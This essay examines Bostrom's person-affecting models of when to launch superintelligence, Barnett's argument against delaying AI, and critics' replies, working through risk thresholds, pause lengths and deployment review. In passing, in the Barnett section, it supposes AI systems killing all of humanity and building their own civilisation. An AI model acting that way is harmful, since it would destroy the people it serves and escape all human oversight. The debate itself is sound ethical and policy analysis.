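Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that very advanced technology could support an enormous population of happy people across the reachable part of the universe. He thought each year of delay was an extremely large loss, because lives worth living go unlived. He still concluded that utilitarians, who want as much total well-being as possible, should put safety before speed, to maximise the chance that humanity ever settles the universe at all.

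Suppose the good future would last a billion years. A year's delay would lose a billionth of it, while cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of it in expectation, as much as ten million years of delay would lose. On these assumptions, almost any review that made extinction less likely would be worth the delay. Counting the roughly 62 million deaths that now occur each year would barely change the total.

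Most of the people in that calculation don't exist yet, so the calculation is hard to state in terms of harm. The counterfactual account compares how well a person's life goes in two worlds, and someone who is never born has no life in the actual world to compare. On this account, extinction would harm the eight billion people it killed but not the people who might have come later, even though the loss of those later people could be far worse. Anyone who supports delay for the sake of future generations therefore has to accept that we can have very strong reasons to prevent a loss that harms nobody.

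### When a 97 per cent risk passes

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks what would be best for people now alive, leaving out future generations. Philosophers call this a *person-affecting* standpoint. He compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, since everyone now alive will eventually die. He rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

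His simplest model offers only two choices, to launch superintelligence now or never. Launching raises people's life expectancy if

(1 − x) × L₁ > L₀

Here x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, L₁ is the average number of years people would have left after a successful launch, and L₀ is the average number they would have left without a launch. Bostrom sets L₀ at 40, roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). For L₁, he assumes that new medicine would permanently give everyone the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries. That rate is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives an average of about 1,400 remaining years (1/0.0007). Launching therefore raises life expectancy as long as x is below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent.

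The arithmetic is correct, but the limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If the new medicine added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33 per cent. If only a tenth of people got the treatment, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the limit 77 per cent, although the other nine-tenths would have no reason to accept any risk.

The limit also falls sharply if people value later years less. At a discount rate of 3 per cent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years counts as about 33 years and a life expectancy of 40 years counts as about 18, so the limit falls to 44 per cent.

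### How long to wait for a safer system

Nobody really has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom's second model allows for waiting. Safety research lowers the risk by a fixed percentage each year, while people go on dying of other causes. His solution amounts to launching as soon as the risk has fallen to

x* = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ is the rate after it, and r is the rate at which research lowers the risk. With m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5 per cent, and research that lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year, x* is about 19 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, it takes eight months to fall that far.

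| Yearly fall in risk | Risk starts at 5% | Starts at 20% | Starts at 50% | Starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 31 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years where this table has 31. A reader who commented on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* noticed the slip, and Bostrom's formula gives the larger figure.)

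Long waits make sense in this model only when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly. If research works fast, a short wait is enough, and if it doesn't reduce the risk at all, waiting doesn't help.

The model probably greatly overstates the harm of waiting. Its constant death rate of 2.5 per cent a year fits a life expectancy of 40 years, but among eight billion people it would mean 200 million deaths a year. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 per cent, because most people now alive have decades left. If the formula uses 0.8 per cent and keeps the same 10 per cent yearly progress, the risk at which launching becomes the best choice falls from 19 per cent to about 6 per cent. If the risk starts at 20 per cent, the best wait is then about eleven years instead of eight months. The true answer is somewhat shorter, since people now alive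 will die at a higher rate as they age.

The formula also shows why people with different death rates could reasonably disagree about the launch date. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch. Waiting a year barely reduces her chance of survival, so she should want the risk to be close to zero before a launch. A patient with a one in ten chance of dying this year should favour a launch once the risk is below about 48 per cent.

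Bostrom observes that the old, the sick and the poor generally have the most to gain from an early launch, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would set an earlier date. He rejects the counterargument that people who have reached seventy have already had a full life. In one study he cites, more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 or over would give up at most a month of a remaining year of life for excellent health.

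### Discounting and the quality of life

Bostrom then adds other assumptions one at a time. This table shows the best wait when research lowers the risk by 10 per cent a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years count 3% less per year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
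| Life after launch is twice as good | No wait | 6.7 years |
| Extra years matter less to people who have many | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

Discounting lengthens the wait because centuries of later life count for less, while the danger of dying soon counts almost in full. A better life after launch shortens the wait. If that life is good enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the good years to start sooner. The last row allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining years and dying immediately, which the basic model treats as a roughly fair bet.

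Even with that caution, humanity takes very large risks in the model. In the bottom right case, it waits 8.4 years and then launches with a 21 per cent chance that everyone dies.

### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

The version most relevant to deployment review separates the time it takes to build a capable enough system from any pause before fully deploying it. Bostrom expects researchers to learn fastest once they can study the real system. He assumes the risk then falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for 3.6 months, 25 per cent a year for the next year, and 5 or 10 per cent a year for the five years after that. At those rates, the first 3.6 months remove about 30 per cent of the risk, and the first 16 months remove nearly half.

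Bostrom finds that if the finished system has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone, the best pause before launch is 3.6 months. If the chance is 20 per cent, the best pause is about 16 months. He also considers a case in which development would normally take ten years and an immediate launch would carry a 20 per cent risk. He finds that if developers could build the system at once, they should do so and then pause for 16 months. He sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

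The exact lengths mean little because they mostly reflect Bostrom's own guesses about when research gets harder. He assumed that progress slows after 3.6 months and again after 16. The general idea is more convincing. If researchers learn most from a pause when they have the real system to study, time spent on a review before deployment is worth more than the same time spent developing the system slowly. The paper therefore supports a longer review of a dangerous system than the June order's 30 days, although critics read it as a call for speed. Bostrom places this pause before the system reaches full scale, so it would have to restrict the developer's own use as well as public release.

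In another version, nobody knows how risky the finished system is, but researchers can test it, and the chance that it fails a test equals the risk. The best policy is to launch the system after a run of passes and keep working on it after failures. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2. In another, it lengthens the wait from 1.3 years to 3.2 and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 per cent to 17.

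Bostrom also warns that a pause could come too early and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. It could push the work into the military or into less careful countries, or it could quietly become permanent. For such reasons, he says his analysis does not, on its own, support any particular policy. He is most favourable to a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead, because such a pause ends when a rival catches up. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos Preview was roughly this kind of pause, though for a much less powerful system.

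### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, favours faster AI development and objects to policies that impose "massive, concrete harms on people alive today" for the sake of benefits that may take billions of years to arrive. He argues that nobody would accept a catastrophic war based on a calculation about the next billion years, because nobody can predict that far ahead. He adds that experts can't even agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years.

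Barnett also thinks "Astronomical Waste" doesn't apply to AI as it does to an asteroid. An asteroid that wiped out complex life might leave the universe empty. AI systems that killed humanity would presumably survive, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. That would be a disaster for the eight billion people who died, but intelligent life would still have a future. If so, the possible deaths of eight billion people have to be weighed against the lives AI could save. Barnett thinks a system able to invent the technology to kill everyone could probably also use it to cure ageing.

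This argument assumes that the lives of those AI systems would have value. Barnett thinks the view that only biological beings can matter morally is confused. Even if he is right, the particular systems that killed everyone might not have lives worth living.

He would accept a one-year delay if it cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he says nearly a billion people would die in that decade. At 170,000 deaths a day, the number is closer to 620 million, but his conclusion still holds, since one point of risk among eight billion people is only 80 million expected deaths. By the same count, a one-year delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.8 points. Someone who cares only about people alive today could therefore support a fairly long review if it lowered the risk enough.

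Barnett thinks the risk of AI ending everyone's life is very low and that delay would hardly reduce it, because aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer through wide use rather than pauses. One reader of his post replied that if society makes a technology safe by living with it, faster change leaves less time to learn. The comparison also assumes that people will still be able to correct mistakes after they happen, as engineers could by studying the wreck of an early air crash.

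Barnett's numbers show that many people may die because of a delay, but calling the delay a harm requires a further argument. If a gunman forces a surgeon to stop an operation, he clearly harms the patient, and a government that blocked a finished and reliable cure for ageing would be doing something similar. The comparison is much weaker for an AI system that nobody has built yet, and weaker still if that system might kill everyone.

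### What the critics say is missing

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. Bostrom counts how long and how well people live, but Häggström says most people also want other things, including a future for humanity after they are gone. He thinks most people would find an offer of a thousand years of life mad if it carried even a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse.

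Häggström also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. A heart patient decides about her own operation, but a company that launches superintelligence makes the decision for everyone. Häggström concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch.

Lack of consent is a stronger objection to launching than to delaying, but delay can still cause a loss. A patient with a one in ten chance of dying this year might vote for a launch, lose the vote and die. Even if the majority was entitled to make her wait, she would be worse off if the launch would have succeeded.

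Another objection starts from a footnote in which Bostrom says that x can stand more generally for the share of humanity expected to die. A reader pointed out that the simplest model therefore treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies the same as the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Hardly anyone would agree to kill 97 people in every hundred so that the other three could live for 1,400 years. The reader added that anyone who cares at all about future generations should think the gamble is even worse than killing 97 per cent of people, because the gamble would probably leave no survivors to have children.

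Bostrom replied that the simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that his later models take more into account. The reader answered that the launch dates those models give also carry large risks. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, for example, the second model's launch date comes when the risk is still 32 per cent.

Bostrom also suggested that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technological progress to continue. This distinction between doing and allowing harm is a better defense for a government that declines to stop a launch than for the company that launches the system, because the government may only be allowing what follows, while the company is doing considerably more.

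### People who do not exist yet

Many readers objected most to leaving out future generations. One said that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked human extinction for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to giving equal weight to everyone who might ever live, and that many leave large debts to their successors. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether there are any. Another reader pointed to survey research in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

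It may not matter exactly how much people care about future generations, because even a little concern would make them wait much longer. One reader reran Bostrom's second model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. With a risk that starts at 20 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 per cent to about 6.

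Bostrom generally answers that he was working out what one standpoint implies. "I would not argue that this is the correct stance," he wrote in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, though he thinks it may form part of a more plausible view. Häggström considers this a way to make a bold claim and retreat to a modest one under attack. That criticism is too harsh, since the paper's title mentions existing people and its opening pages state the restriction plainly. But the sentence in its conclusion that calls surgery the appropriate analogy doesn't repeat the restriction, and a minister who read only that sentence could easily take it as advice.

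### A loss to the living, and whether it is a harm

Bostrom mostly writes about the "costs" of waiting and seldom uses the word "harm". His argument requires only that people now alive lose something if the system is delayed. Someone who thinks delay merely withholds a benefit can accept this, while holding that old age, not the delay, killed those who died waiting.

On the counterfactual account, a delay harms the people who die during it if an earlier launch would have let them live for centuries. If that launch would have killed everyone, the delay benefits them by giving them their last years. Nobody can tell beforehand whether a delay will harm or benefit these people, and if the system is never launched, nobody will find out afterwards either.

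Under Hanser's test, a government that forbids a launch prevents a rescue only if a rescue was really coming. That is hard to say when the launch carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction. The government also protects people who never agreed to that risk, so it has a much better justification than a regulator that holds back a cancer test.

None of this makes a short hold on an ordinary model equivalent to millions of deaths. The figure of 2.2 million applies only if a thirteen-day hold on release would delay a cure for ageing by thirteen days. But work on the next model can continue during a hold, so the hold may delay the cure by much less, or not at all.
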